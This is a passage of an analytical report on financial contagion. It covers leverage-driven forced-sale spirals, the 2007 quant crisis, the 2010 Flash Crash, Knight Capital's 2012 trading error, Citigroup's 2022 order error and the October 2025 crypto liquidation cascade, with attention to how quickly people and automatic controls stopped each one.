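The size of a forced-sale spiral depends on how much the funds have to sell after a given loss. A fund with assets of 100 and equity of 20 has a leverage of 5. If prices fall by 1%, its assets drop to 99 and its equity to 19. To keep its leverage at 5, it can hold only 95 in assets, so it has to sell 4.

Suppose each unit sold lowers the price by 0.1%. Selling the 4 units then causes a second fall of 0.4%, which forces the fund to sell about 1.6 more, and so on. Each fall is 0.4 times the one before, and all the falls total about 1.7%.

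With two such funds in the same asset, the second fall is 0.8%, because both funds have to sell. With three it is 1.2%, larger than the first, and the falls no longer die out. In general, the ratio of each fall to the one before is

m = k × sum over all funds of (L_i − 1) × A_i

where k is the price impact of selling one unit (here 0.001), L_i is fund i's leverage and A_i is its assets. If m is below 1, an initial fall of r grows to r / (1 − m) and stops. If m is 1 or more, the formula gives no limit.

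The formula is a first-order approximation: it treats the funds' holdings as constant, although each sale leaves them with less to sell next time. Repeating the calculation round by round with shrinking holdings gives smaller totals:

| Number of funds | Second fall | Total fall, holdings constant | Total fall, holdings shrinking |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.4% | 1.7% | 1.6% |
| 2 | 0.8% | 5% | 3.8% |
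| 3 | 1.2% | No limit | 11.5% |

With three funds, the falls grow to almost 1.5% and start to shrink only once the funds' combined assets drop below 250, where m equals 1. By the end, the funds have lost 46% of their equity after an initial fall of 1%. This assumes that nobody else buys and that the price impact of a sale stays constant. In practice, bargain hunters eventually buy, and they may have helped cause the rebound on 10 August.

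For market-neutral funds the multiplier is slightly higher, L_i instead of L_i − 1, because a short position grows as it loses money. Suppose a fund with equity of 100 has bought 400 of shares and sold short another 400. If the shares it bought fall by 1% and the shares it shorted rise by 1%, the fund loses 8. Its remaining equity of 92 supports positions of 736 at 8:1 leverage, but it still has 396 + 404 = 800, so it must close 64. The formula for a fund that only buys would give 56.

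Funds can also cross the threshold without any of them borrowing more. If m is 0.8 for two funds, a rise in price impact of just over 25% pushes it above 1.

### Overlapping portfolios

Real funds share only some of their holdings. Suppose each of the three funds keeps half its assets in a shared investment and half in one that no other fund owns, and that selling a unit of any of these investments lowers its price by 0.1%. If each fund sells equal amounts of its two investments, m falls from 1.2 to 0.4, of which 0.3 comes from the shared investment and 0.1 from the separate ones.

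Research on *overlapping portfolios* covers the general case, in which many institutions hold many assets in different proportions. One model that Caccioli reviews uses a table of the probabilities that one institution's default causes another's through the assets they share. The table's largest eigenvalue measures how strongly it amplifies a shock. This eigenvalue serves the same purpose as the number of further defaults per default in Gai and Kapadia's model, and has the same threshold of 1.

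A version of this approach, applied to the 2007 balance sheets of US commercial banks, had some success identifying which banks failed between 2008 and 2011.

Caccioli also describes a comparison between institutions that do nothing until they are insolvent and then sell everything, and institutions that sell a little after each loss to restore their leverage. In the model, the second kind makes the system less stable, especially when they try to reach their target leverage quickly. They sell after every loss, so even a small one can start a spiral.

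A fund sometimes has good reason to sell. If its leverage is 5 and it keeps all its positions, a 20% price fall wipes out its capital, and any further fall costs its lenders money. Selling early protects the fund but causes losses for others that hold the same shares, and a fund that holds on alone still loses money when the others sell.

Leverage limits can have a similar effect. Caccioli describes a model by Thurner and colleagues in which funds borrow from banks to buy underpriced assets. This normally steadies the market, but when the funds are close to their maximum leverage, a small price fall triggers margin calls and forced sales. Using the same model, Poledna and colleagues found that two sets of banking rules made the system more stable when leverage was low, but less stable when it was high because the rules then made funds sell at the same time.

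A fund that can estimate its price impact can calculate its own contribution to m from its assets and leverage, but the total also depends on the positions of funds it knows nothing about.

### Evidence from individual trades

In a second paper with the same main title, *What Happened To The Quants In August 2007?*, Khandani and Lo (2008) used trade-by-trade data to look for the selling directly. They ranked 1,500 US shares on five measures that quantitative funds commonly used, such as a company's book value relative to its share price and the share's recent price rise. If funds were closing portfolios built on these measures, the shares at the top and bottom of the rankings should have traded unusually heavily.

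In early August, the rankings explained more than 10% of the differences in turnover between shares. They had never explained as much as 5% before July. This is better evidence than the simulated losses alone, because it is based on trading volume in the shares that such funds would have had to buy or sell.

Khandani and Lo also saw signs in the data that the heaviest selling came in two waves, a brief one on 1 August from 10:45 to 11:30 am and a longer one on 6 August from when the market opened until about 1 pm. The large losses began only after the second wave.

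The forced sales may have moved prices so far partly because other traders stopped absorbing them. Market-makers buy when others want to sell and sell when others want to buy, in return for a small profit. By 2007 hedge funds did much of this trading, and unlike the exchanges' official market-makers, they could stop whenever they liked. Khandani and Lo simulated a market-making strategy that traded every five minutes. On 8 August it lost an average of 0.19% per trade, about 12 times the average's usual daily variation in July. They infer that many of these hedge funds withdrew that day, after two days of smaller losses.

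Trading had become more expensive well before then. By their estimate, a $5,000 trade on 26 July moved a price as much as a trade of about $353,000 had on 2 July. This comparison is less precise than it looks, because it assumes that price impact rises with the logarithm of a trade's size, which turns a 50% increase in the estimated coefficient into a 70-fold difference in dollars. But even a 50% increase would raise the forced-sale multiplier by half.

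In their first paper, Khandani and Lo described a sudden liquidation on 7 and 8 August. In their second, they found signs of selling throughout July and added the withdrawal of market-makers as a cause. They also dropped their earlier claim that some people in the industry knew what had happened, and now thought that even those directly involved might not have seen the whole picture.

### One liquidation or a common shock

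The funds might instead have suffered a common shock. Shares that look cheap relative to a company's book value often belong to companies in financial difficulty, which suffer most when credit becomes scarce. Funds that had bought such shares would all have lost money as the mortgage crisis spread, even if none had been forced to sell. Khandani and Lo found that their simulated portfolios of cheap shares did start to fall at the beginning of July, and they acknowledge that such a decline may simply reflect changing valuations.

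A common shock explains the slow decline in July better than it explains the sharp losses of 7–9 August. By the close on Monday 13 August, all five portfolios built on the rankings were within 2% of their values on the morning of 8 August. Prices should have stayed down if investors had learned that the shares were worth less. The main market indexes were also calm on the first two days, which counts against a shock to the whole market, though not against one that affected only the shares these funds preferred.

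Crowding is harder to rule out. Many funds held the same positions, and several may have chosen in early August to borrow less, without realising how much their combined sales would move prices. In that case, the selling would have begun without any fund in distress. Khandani and Lo accept this possibility, and the rebound is as consistent with it as with a single forced liquidation.

One detail in Khandani and Lo's results suggests that there were several sellers. The portfolio that someone seemed to be closing on 1 August probably held shares with high earnings relative to price and was short shares whose prices had recently risen strongly. The portfolio being closed on 6 August seemed to have the opposite positions. If these readings are right, a single fund closing one portfolio is unlikely to account for both waves of selling. However, Khandani and Lo inferred the positions from price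 charts, so this evidence is weak.

Dated records of each fund's positions, trades and margin calls could show whether the losses began with one liquidation or with crowding. If one liquidation started them, one fund should have sold first, and the others only after losing money. If crowding was the cause, many funds should have started selling at about the same time, before any of them had lost much. The funds' lenders had such records, but Khandani and Lo had no access to them and described their conclusions as tentative and speculative.

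There is fairly strong evidence that funds were closing similar portfolios, but only weak evidence that a single fund sold first. The later losses count as contagion under either explanation, provided that some funds sold because others' sales had cost them money. Which explanation is right matters more for prevention, because a lender can limit the leverage of one large fund, but to detect crowding someone has to add up the positions of all the funds.

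### Forced sales in 2026

Some more recent forced sales had milder effects. The Bank of England's *Financial Policy Committee Record* (November 2026) reports that shares in AI companies fell sharply after the US midterm elections, as investors reconsidered the scale, pace and cost of AI investment, and that some hedge funds made the fall worse by cutting their leverage. It also cites market intelligence suggesting that hedge funds' deleveraging contributed to a rise in French government bond yields, which means a fall in the bonds' prices.

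Each case also had a common cause. In one, investors had new doubts about AI earnings, and in the other, fiscal and political uncertainty was pushing up French yields. The hedge funds' sales added to these moves but did not start them.

The third episode, in South Korea, involved leveraged exchange-traded funds, which investors can buy and sell on a stock exchange. Such a fund typically promises a fixed multiple of an index's daily return. If the multiple is two, a fund with 100 of investors' money holds a position of 200. When the index falls by 1%, the fund has 98 left and a position of 198, but it must reduce that position to 196 to keep the multiple at two, so it sells 2. This is the forced-sale formula at a leverage of 2, applied daily under a published rule. After a rise the fund has to buy, so it can amplify price moves in both directions. The Bank of England said that recent volatility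 in South Korean shares had provided evidence that this rebalancing can make falls worse.

Spillovers to other markets were limited in all three episodes. This could be because the multiplier was high enough to enlarge the price falls but still below 1, or because the sellers had few large positions elsewhere. The record doesn't include figures for the forced sales, so it's unclear which explanation applies. It also doesn't include the number of hedge funds that were automated, and the exchange-traded funds follow fixed rules, so these episodes aren't direct evidence about AI agents.

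Despite this outcome, the Bank warned that in a more severe shock, losses on shares could lead investors to cut their positions in other markets, including government bonds.

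## May 2010 and August 2012: trading algorithms that went wrong in minutes

In August 2007, fund managers could study their losses overnight before the market reopened. In the Flash Crash of 6 May 2010, by contrast, the main US share indexes fell 4 to 5 percentage points between 2:40 and 2:47 pm and had regained most of that by 3 pm. On 1 August 2012, a faulty program at the broker Knight Capital traded shares for 45 minutes and cost the firm more than $460 million.

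The programs in both cases followed fixed rules, so the two events give little evidence of how AI agents would trade. They are better evidence of how quickly people can stop a program of any kind.

### The Flash Crash

Share prices were already falling on 6 May because of bad economic news from Europe. At 2:32 pm New York time, a mutual fund company began to sell 75,000 E-Mini contracts, worth about $4.1 billion, to protect shares it owned against a further fall. The E-Mini is a futures contract whose price follows the S&P 500 index of large US companies. A joint report that September by staff of the SEC, which regulates US securities markets, and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which regulates futures, described the sale but did not name the seller. Officials confirmed that it was Waddell & Reed, according to the Los Angeles Times (2010).

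The company used an algorithm that aimed to sell, in each minute, 9% of the number of contracts traded in the previous minute, with no limit on price or time. The company had previously taken more than five hours to sell the same number of contracts, using manual trading and several algorithms that accounted for price, time and volume. This time the sale took about 20 minutes.

A volume target normally slows a sale when few people are trading. If 10,000 contracts change hands in one minute, the algorithm sells 900 in the next, and if 50,000 do, it sells 4,500. But high volume does not always mean many buyers, because the same contracts can change hands several times.

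That afternoon, high-frequency traders, firms whose programs buy and sell within fractions of a second and hold very little at any time, first bought from the mutual fund company and other sellers. After several minutes they began to sell, competing with those sellers for the remaining buyers, and they traded many contracts back and forth with each other. In the 14 seconds from 2:45:13, they traded more than 27,000 contracts, about half of all E-Mini trading, while adding only about 200 to their combined holdings. The mutual fund company's algorithm counted all of these trades as volume, so it sold faster.

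By then most other buyers had withdrawn, and the offers to buy E-Minis had shrunk to less than 1% of their level that morning. The SEC (2010) published these preliminary figures later in May, as changes from the previous day's close:

| Time (pm) | S&P 500 index | E-Mini | Largest S&P 500 fund |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2:00 | −1.78% | −1.78% | −1.81% |
| 2:40 | −4.35% | −4.43% | −4.45% |
| Low, 2:45–2:47 | −8.58% | −9.18% | −10.12% |
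| 3:00 | −4.90% | −5.12% | −5.05% |
| 4:00 | −3.30% | −3.48% | −3.37% |

At 2:45:28, the futures exchange's computer paused E-Mini trading for five seconds. It does this when it detects that *stop-loss orders*, which are instructions to sell once the price falls to a set level, could trigger one another. According to IFM (2011), a training institute for the futures industry, traders could enter, change or cancel orders during the pause but could not complete a trade. The E-Mini was then at its lowest price of the day, and it began to recover when trading resumed.

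The timing is fairly good evidence that the pause helped, though the low price might have attracted buyers anyway. The algorithm kept selling until about 2:51, and during the 23-minute rebound, investors who were reducing their positions sold more than 110,000 contracts, about ten times as many as in the same minutes of the previous three days. The price rose despite this selling because other investors were now willing to buy that many contracts.

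The fall had meanwhile reached the share market through arbitrage, buying something where it is cheap and selling it, or a close equivalent, where it is expensive. If the futures price implies an index of 1,080 while the shares still trade at 1,100, a trader can buy futures, sell shares and earn 20 when the two prices meet. These trades support the futures price but push down share prices. In *Crash Cart*, CFTC commissioner Chilton (2010) said that arbitragers spread the disruption to other markets within minutes.

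Individual shares fared much worse than the indexes. Many market-makers' programs stopped trading when prices moved too far, so that staff could check whether the prices were real. Customers' automatic orders to sell at any price were then filled at whatever bids were left, some of them a penny. More than 20,000 trades in over 300 shares and funds were at prices at least 60% away from those a few minutes earlier, and the exchanges later cancelled them. They were a tiny fraction of the roughly 7 million trades made between 2:40 and 3:00. Most prices recovered so quickly that no major firm failed.

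### Disagreement over the cause

The regulators give the mutual fund company's order a central place in their account, and their figures partly support this. Between 2:32 and 2:45, the algorithm sold about 35,000 contracts. All the investors who were reducing their positions rather than trading in and out, including the algorithm, sold more than 80,000, while those adding to theirs bought only about 50,000, a gap of about 30,000. Without the algorithm's 35,000, buying would have slightly exceeded selling.

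This calculation assumes that the buyers would have bought as much if prices had not fallen, which is doubtful. By the same calculation, other investors did more than half of the selling. The E-Mini had already lost 1.78% by 2:00, half an hour before the order began. Commenting on the finished report, Chilton said there was "no one culprit".

In a June 2010 survey, more than 80% of US retail financial advisers named excessive reliance on computers and high-frequency trading as the main contributors to the crash. *The Flash Crash*, a study based on the futures exchange's record of individual trades, found that high-frequency traders did not cause the crash and traded the same way they had on the previous three days. They may still have made the fall worse by selling as prices dropped. If so, a firm that tested its program on those three days would not have found the problem.

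Other researchers looked for a cause in market conditions before the order arrived. Easley, López de Prado and O'Hara (2011) argued that market-makers had been trading with increasingly one-sided and better-informed customers, which gave them reason to leave. Andersen and Bondarenko (2014) replied that the measure behind this claim peaked after the crash and so could not have predicted it. Menkveld and Yueshen (2019) argued that arbitrage between the E-Mini and the share market broke down shortly before the steepest part of the fall, so sellers of futures were cut off from buyers of shares. Their argument is compatible with the regulators' account if arbitrage first carried the selling into shares and then failed.

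In 2015, US authorities also charged a London trader, Navinder Sarao, with placing large E-Mini sell orders that he meant to cancel, including on the day of the crash. He pleaded guilty in 2016. Such orders can make a market look weaker than it is, but Sarao had switched off his program a few minutes before the worst of the fall.

The large order probably contributed to the crash, but there is little reason to think it would have had the same effect in a calm market. As buyers withdrew, the price impact in the forced-sale formula rose, so each contract sold pushed the price down further. The algorithm had no instruction to respond to this change.

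### Knight Capital's missed server

Knight handled about 10% of all trading in US-listed shares, and large brokers such as TD Ameritrade and E-Trade sent it their customers' orders, according to AP (2013). One of its programs split each customer order into smaller ones and sent them to exchanges. The program still contained code for a function called Power Peg, which Knight had stopped using in 2003.

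Power Peg had originally used a counter to stop sending orders once it had bought or sold enough. In 2005, Knight moved the counter to another part of the program without retesting Power Peg. In July 2012, Knight installed new code for a New York Stock Exchange scheme and reused the switch that had formerly turned on Power Peg. A technician mistakenly copied the new code to only seven of the eight servers, and no one checked the work, according to the SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013).

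When the market opened on 1 August, the seven updated servers worked correctly. On the eighth server, the switch turned on Power Peg, which kept sending orders for shares the customer had already received. From 212 customer orders, Knight made about 4 million trades in 154 different shares. It ended up owning about $3.5 billion of unwanted shares and had sold short about $3.15 billion of others.

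Knight's system had started to e-mail warnings to a group of staff at 8:01 am, 89 minutes before the market opened. It sent 97 e-mails, each with the error "Power Peg disabled". Knight had not designed these messages as alerts, and staff generally did not read them.

Knight's senior staff saw a large position building up when the market opened, in an account for trades that the firm's systems could not match to a customer order. The account had a $2 million limit, but the limit was not linked to any control that could stop trading, and the monitoring screen did not show it. At that morning's average rate of about $148 million of new positions a minute, Knight would have passed the limit in under a second.

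Its technicians then reasonably but wrongly suspected the new code and removed it from the seven servers that were working properly. This turned on Power Peg on those servers too.

The SEC had adopted a rule in November 2010 that required brokers to have automatic limits on the orders they send to the market. Knight's compliance staff had concluded that the firm met the rule, after a review that did not consider what would happen if this program malfunctioned. Knight had already lost nearly $7.5 million in October 2011, when one of its trading desks mistakenly used test data to quote prices in the real market. It changed the system involved without considering whether other systems could send erroneous orders. The SEC fined Knight $12 million in the agency's first case under the rule (SEC, 2013).

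### How the loss stopped at Knight's owners

Knight had about $1.5 billion in equity before the accident and lost roughly 30% of it. The firm was still solvent, but it had only about $365 million in cash. US brokers must hold a minimum amount of liquid capital, called net capital, which they calculate after deducting part of the value of risky positions. The SEC found that the accident caused "significant net capital problems". The losses nearly bankrupted the firm, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Knight Capital’s massive trading error results in $12-million SEC fine* (2013).

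The problem stayed inside the firm partly because Knight sold the unwanted shares to Goldman Sachs at a discount, which turned a large and uncertain loss into a known one. It also helped that Knight's purchases and short sales were nearly equal in value. A 1% fall in all share prices would have cost Knight $35 million on the shares it owned but earned it $31.5 million on those it had sold short.

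Settlement rules gave Knight time, because in 2012 buyers of US shares paid for them three business days after the trade. Payment for the trades of Wednesday 1 August was due on Monday 6 August. The firms Knight had traded with also had their claims on a clearing house rather than on Knight, so they did not need to work out whether Knight could pay them. If the trades had settled at once, as many crypto trades do, Knight would not have had those three days.

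By that Monday, a group of investors had agreed to put in $400 million for a claim on roughly 70% of the company. The share price had fallen by about three-quarters in two days. Existing shareholders therefore bore most of the loss, and the firm's lenders and customers did not have to write anything off.

TD Ameritrade, which sent orders to Knight, was one of the investors. Its investment fits Rogers and Veraart's model, in which firms that would suffer from a failure have a reason to pay for a rescue. But the investors also got a large share of a working business at a low price, which may have been reason enough. The following year Knight merged with GETCO, a trading firm that had also invested.

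Much of the $460 million that Knight lost went to other traders rather than being destroyed, because when Knight bought shares at too high a price, somebody else sold them at that price. Some investors did worse than they would have otherwise. In 37 of the stocks, Knight made more than half of all trades during those 45 minutes, and the price moved by more than 10%.

Knight might not have survived if the program had run longer. It lost an average of about $10 million a minute while the program ran. At that rate, its cash would have covered 36 minutes of losses and its equity about two and a half hours. After that, its creditors would have begun to lose money too.

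### Noticing, diagnosing, deciding and acting

To stop a program that has gone wrong, people have to notice the problem, find its cause, choose a response and carry it out.

| Stage | Flash Crash | Knight Capital |
|---|---|---|
| Noticing | E-Mini down 4.4% by 2:40 pm, eight minutes after the sale began | Warnings from 8:01 am, unread; staff saw the positions at the 9:30 opening |
| Diagnosing | Nearly five months, until the joint report | Wrong at first; part of the 45 minutes |
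| Deciding | The exchange had fixed its response in advance | No written procedure; part of the 45 minutes |
| Acting | Pause at 2:45:28 pm, for five seconds | Orders stopped at about 10:15 am |

Knight's staff noticed the positions almost at once and spent most of the 45 minutes diagnosing the problem and deciding what to do. They could have stopped the unwanted trades without knowing the cause by disconnecting the program, but that would also have stopped customers' orders. The SEC concluded that technicians needed clear guidance on when to disconnect a faulty system.

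If Knight had disconnected after five minutes, it would have held about $740 million of unwanted positions and, at the same percentage loss, lost about $50 million. This estimate is rough because the attempted repair probably made losses accumulate faster later on.

The exchange's pause worked without anyone needing to know the cause of the crash, which researchers still dispute. The pause's designers only had to decide beforehand which price movements were dangerous enough to justify a stop. The pause was also brief enough to do little harm if it proved unnecessary. Nobody stopped the selling algorithm, which finished its order while the price was rising.

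People were more useful after the pause, when staff at firms whose programs had shut down checked their data and positions and decided whether to resume trading. They could do this within minutes because no one had to find the original cause first.

### Citigroup's basket order of May 2022

Ten years after Knight's accident, a mistake by a trader at Citigroup's London broker tested newer controls. On 2 May 2022, the trader meant to sell a basket of European shares worth $58 million but typed 58 million into the field for the number of units. Each unit was worth about $7,684, so the order came to $444 billion.

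The trader checked the value before sending the order, but looked at a field that relied on an outside price feed. The feed was unavailable and the system used a price of −1, so the screen showed −58,000,000, close to what the trader expected. A warning box then listed 711 messages, but only the first 18 were visible without scrolling. The trader overrode every message that the system allowed traders to override, then clicked "OK" on a final message that gave the value as about $196 billion, according to the FCA's *Final Notice* (2024).

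Automatic controls stopped most of the order, at these stages:

| Stage | Share orders | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Basket as entered | 349 | $444 billion |
| Blocked at entry by limits traders could not override | 58 | $248 billion |
| Rejected by the trading system | 7 | $7 billion |
| Suspended after selling had begun | 242 | $163 billion |
| Still active when the trader cancelled | 42 | $24.6 billion |

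The algorithm was also set to spread the sale over the rest of the day. Citigroup sold only $1.4 billion of shares before the trader cancelled the order, but that was 24 times the intended amount. An index of European shares outside the UK fell to just over 4% below its previous close within five minutes of the first sales, and recovered within a few more minutes. Citigroup lost $48 million, about a tenth of Knight's loss.

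People were less reliable than the automatic limits. The trader noticed an unexpected position at 09:07, more than ten minutes after selling began at 08:56:40. It took about another three and a half minutes to find the error, decide to cancel and, after several attempts, succeed. Citigroup therefore responded about three times as fast as Knight, but the market had fallen by the time anyone at the firm identified the cause.

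The staff of the usual monitoring desk were on leave, and the desk covering for them did not pass on 284 alerts about unusually large orders. The covering staff were phoning other trading desks and reading the news to find out why the market had dropped. Another monitoring team's software filtered out most of the alerts. That team e-mailed about the problem at 09:31, 20 minutes after the trader had cancelled the order, and followed up four hours later.

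A limit on the total value of a basket would have blocked the whole order. Citigroup's New York desk had had such a limit since 2013, and it was $4 billion by the time of the incident, but the London desk had none. Another control suspended trading in a share after its price had moved too far. Staff had raised its threshold from 5% to 15% in March 2020, when the pandemic made markets volatile, and had not reviewed it since. Citigroup restored the 5% threshold within four days of the incident and added the basket limit within eleven.

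As at Knight, there had been earlier warnings. In May 2018, Citigroup's staff sent an order to buy 2 million shares to a closing auction with no price limit and without the matching sale, and the firm lost $2.7 million. It added checks for that kind of order. In its *Final Notice* (2024), the Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), the UK's bank supervisor, found that it had repeatedly told Citigroup its trading controls were poor. It also found that the firm tested its systems one at a time, without following an order through all of them. The FCA and the PRA together fined Citigroup almost £62 million. The case was the PRA's first enforcement action under its algorithmic trading rules, according to the barristers' chambers 11KBW (2024).

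Controls had improved in one important respect. Knight had nothing that could stop its program automatically, while Citigroup's limits and suspensions stopped about 94% of the mistaken order. However, such limits catch a typing error in a single large order more easily than millions of small orders from a faulty program, so the incident does not show how Citigroup's systems would have handled a failure like Knight's.

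## October 2025: automatic liquidation on crypto futures exchanges

Crypto futures exchanges use automatic controls to close customers' positions, including profitable ones as a last resort. On 10 October 2025, after US President Donald Trump announced a 100% tariff on Chinese imports, these exchanges closed positions worth more than $19 billion within 24 hours, by the most widely quoted estimate. They closed much of that in about 40 minutes.

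The exchanges' liquidation programs follow fixed rules. The traders included people and programs, and studies of the event do not report how many were AI agents. The exchanges applied the same margin rules to every trader.

### From margin to auto-deleveraging

A *perpetual future* is a contract that tracks the price of an asset, such as Bitcoin, and never expires. Regular *funding* payments between traders who have bought the contract (*longs*) and traders who have sold it (*shorts*) keep its price close to the asset's. When the contract's price is above the asset's, longs pay shorts, which encourages selling.

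Traders can open positions in perpetuals with little money up front. Chitra (2025), in *Autodeleveraging*, reports that some crypto exchanges allow leverage of up to 125 times, against about 10 to 15 times for share-index futures in Chicago. In 2024, centralised crypto exchanges handled about $58.5 trillion of trades in perpetuals, more than three times the value of their trades in the coins themselves.

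Suppose a trader buys one contract at 100 with 10 of equity. At a price of p, the trader's equity is p − 90. The exchange requires a *maintenance margin* of 5% of the position's current value, so it starts a liquidation when

p − 90 = 0.05 × p

which gives a price of about 94.7. The equity runs out at 90, the *bankruptcy price*.

| Contract price | Trader's equity | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10 | Position stays open |
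| 94.7 | 4.7 | Exchange starts to sell |
| 90 | 0 | A sale here just covers the loss |
| 85 | −5 | A sale here leaves 5 unpaid |

Every long has a short on the other side. A short who sold at 100 has made 15 when the price reaches 85, but the long has only 10 to pay with. The exchange takes the missing 5 from an *insurance fund* built up from fees. *Slippage-at-Risk (SaR)* (2026) sets out the arithmetic for many positions at once. If ten traders each leave 5 unpaid and the fund holds 30, the exchange still lacks 20.

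The exchange covers the remaining loss by auto-deleveraging. If the insurance fund is empty, the exchange matches the insolvent long position with a profitable short and closes both at 90. The short seller makes 10 instead of 15, and the exchange owes nothing. This step does not push the price down directly, because nobody sells a contract on the open market.

Hyperliquid, an exchange that runs on its own blockchain, has an intermediate step. If a trader's equity falls below two-thirds of the maintenance margin, a vault that holds other users' money takes over the position, according to OtterSec's *Auto reverse-engineering the Hyperliquid risk engine, with some agentic help*. In the example, this happens at about 93.1. Hyperliquid closes winning positions only if the vault cannot keep the market solvent.

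Traditional clearing houses can also make winners share a loss, but people usually decide when. In March 2022, when nickel prices soared, the London Metal Exchange suspended trading and cancelled completed trades, which led to lawsuits. Chitra, Thogiti and colleagues argue in *Autodeleveraging as Online Learning* (2026) that crypto exchanges cannot safely pause to work out who should bear a loss, because their customers can withdraw at any hour and a pause could start a run.

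### A hedge that disappears

Auto-deleveraging can pass a loss to someone who was not betting on the price. In a *basis trade*, for example, a trader owns a token worth 100 and has sold one contract on it at 100. A gain on the contract offsets any loss on the token, and the trader earns the funding payments.

The price falls to 85, and the exchange closes the short at 90. The trader has lost 15 on the token, made 10 on the contract, and now owns a token with no hedge. With the hedge in place, the trader would have neither gained nor lost. Now the result depends on what the trader does next:

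| Trader's choice | If the price then falls to 80 | If it recovers to 95 |
|---|---|---|
| Sells the token at 85 | −5 | −5 |
| Keeps the token | −10 | +5 |

A trader who fears a further fall, or who borrowed to buy the token, may sell at once. That sale lowers the price for everyone else, so a default on one contract can lead to forced sales of the token itself.

Most exchanges choose which winning positions to close by ranking them on percentage profit multiplied by leverage, a formula introduced by BitMEX, an early crypto futures exchange. They close the highest-ranked position completely before starting on the next. The formula treats a hedge like any other winning bet, and the exchange may not know about the token that the position hedges if the trader keeps it elsewhere.

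FTI Consulting's *The Crypto Crash of October 2025* (2025) describes well-hedged traders whose short positions shrank or disappeared on 10 October, and Sentora's *Weekly Key Metrics* describes a feedback loop that day as basis trades unwound. The mechanism is credible, but neither report measures how much the traders then sold, so its contribution to the crash is unknown.

### The 40 minutes

By early October, many traders had borrowed to bet on rising prices. Funding rates, which rise when demand for such bets exceeds demand for bets on falling prices, had climbed from about 10% a year to nearly 30% by 6 October, according to FTI Consulting.

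Accounts differ on when the tariff news came. White, in *Anatomy of a crypto meltdown*, puts Trump's post at 4:50 pm, which is 20:50 UTC if she means Washington time. Amberdata, a company that sells crypto market data, puts it at 14:57 UTC and asks why the worst selling began almost six hours later. The two times may refer to an earlier threat and the later announcement of the 100% rate. Data from Hyperliquid's order book fit that reading. Lim (2026), in *Two-Regime Liquidity Recovery After a Perpetual Futures Liquidation Cascade*, found that the gap between buying and selling prices there widened slightly around 15:00, partly recovered, and then jumped after 21:00.

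Amberdata counted these liquidations:

| Time (UTC) | Positions liquidated | Average per hour |
|---|---|---|
| 13:00–20:50 | $0.92 billion | $0.12 billion |
| 20:50–21:30 | $6.93 billion | $10.39 billion |
| 21:30–03:00 | $2.05 billion | $0.37 billion |

About 84% of the total came from longs, whose liquidation adds to selling. In the worst minute, 21:15, exchanges liquidated $3.21 billion.

Most buyers had withdrawn by then. Seven exchanges together had about $54 million of offers to buy Bitcoin perpetuals within 0.5% of the market price before the crash, but only $170,000 at 21:27. As in the Flash Crash, market-makers could withdraw at any time.

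White puts the tariff post at 20:50, and Hyperliquid began auto-deleveraging 26 minutes later, at 21:16. Chitra and colleagues count 16 rounds by 21:27. The exchange's public log shows nearly 35,000 closures, affecting more than 19,000 accounts. Binance, the largest crypto exchange, said prices reached their lowest point between 21:20 and 21:21.

People played little part in these events. Jeff Yan, Hyperliquid's founder, told Fortune (2026) that he watched the data and prayed, and that within an hour he was confident the system had worked as intended. The heaviest liquidations lasted less than an hour. BitMEX said its staff checked large price moves during the crash before relying on them, and that this prevented wrongful liquidations. BitMEX was promoting its own system over its rivals', but its claim suggests that people can still intervene if an exchange has given them a specific decision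 to make.

Bitcoin's price also gave little warning of the October crash. In *Where does the criticality live?*, Garcia Seuma (2026) looked for a pattern that often comes before a tipping point, in which a system takes longer and longer to recover from small disturbances. Bitcoin's price showed this pattern before five of seven crashes between 2022 and 2025, but not before those of February and October 2025, which both followed sudden tariff news. A supervisor relying on this signal would have had no reason to act on 10 October.

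### Collateral at 65 cents

Many traders used *pooled margin*, in which all the assets in an account support all its positions. This saves money in calm markets, because gains on one position cover losses on another, but in a crash, a fall in one asset can lead the exchange to liquidate everything in the account.

USDe is a token designed to be worth one dollar. It fell to about $0.65 on Binance but barely moved on Curve, a trading platform that runs on a blockchain, according to The Defiant's *Is Binance to Blame?*. Binance valued its customers' collateral at the prices on its own market.

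Suppose a trader deposits 100 USDe and buys Bitcoin contracts worth $1,000, and Bitcoin then falls by 4%. With USDe at one dollar, the trader has $60 of equity, above the required maintenance margin of $48. If the exchange values USDe at $0.65, the trader has only $25 of equity, and the exchange starts liquidating the position. The same account would have survived on an exchange that used prices from several markets.

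Two other tokens, WBETH and BNSOL, did even worse. They represent holdings of two major cryptocurrencies, ether and SOL, that holders have locked up to earn income. WBETH fell to $431 on Binance while ether never fell below $3,435, and BNSOL fell to $35 while SOL stayed above $168, according to 1Token's *Binance Assets Depeg Amid Market Volatility*. Binance had announced days earlier that it would start valuing both tokens by the coins behind them when calculating margin.

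These prices probably made the crash worse but did not start it. Binance said these tokens fell severely after 21:36, a quarter of an hour after the market's lowest point (The Block, *Binance pays $283 million in compensation following Friday's depegs, covering user losses*, 2025). In January 2026, Binance added that about 75% of liquidations came before its price indexes went wrong (Cryptonewz, 2026).

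Binance has an obvious interest in this order of events, but Amberdata's figures support it, putting 79% of liquidations before 21:30. Amberdata names a collapse in collateral at 20:50 as the trigger, though the tariff post is a simpler explanation for what happened at that minute. Smaller price gaps may also have opened before 21:36, and the $2 billion of liquidations after 21:30, which faulty prices could have affected, is still a large amount.

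### Why the counts differ

The two main estimates of liquidations are more than $19 billion in 24 hours and Amberdata's $9.89 billion in 14 hours. The longer period explains only part of the gap, because Amberdata's total would have reached about $13.6 billion if liquidations had continued for another ten hours at the rate it recorded after 21:30.

Coverage probably matters more. Fortune reported that CoinGlass, another data company, attributed more than $10 billion of liquidations to Hyperliquid alone. That is more than Amberdata's total for nine exchanges, so the two companies cannot be counting the same things. The two figures add up to roughly $20 billion, which would make sense if Amberdata left out most of Hyperliquid's liquidations, but this is a guess.

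Garcia Seuma (2026) warns in *Measuring the engine of a liquidation cascade* that simply summing the liquidations in Hyperliquid's log doubles the total, because the log attaches the liquidation record to both sides of each trade. Binance no longer publishes its detailed liquidation files. The best-documented figure therefore covers only Hyperliquid between 21:16 and 21:27, when Chitra and colleagues found about $2.1 billion in liquidations in public records.

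These totals don't measure how much traders lost. The figure of about $19.3 billion is the size of the positions, although SKrypto's *Gone in 60 Seconds*, on a law firm's blog, describes it as value destroyed. At 10x leverage, traders would have put up only about $1.9 billion of their own money to hold those positions.

### What the tariff news caused and what the rules added

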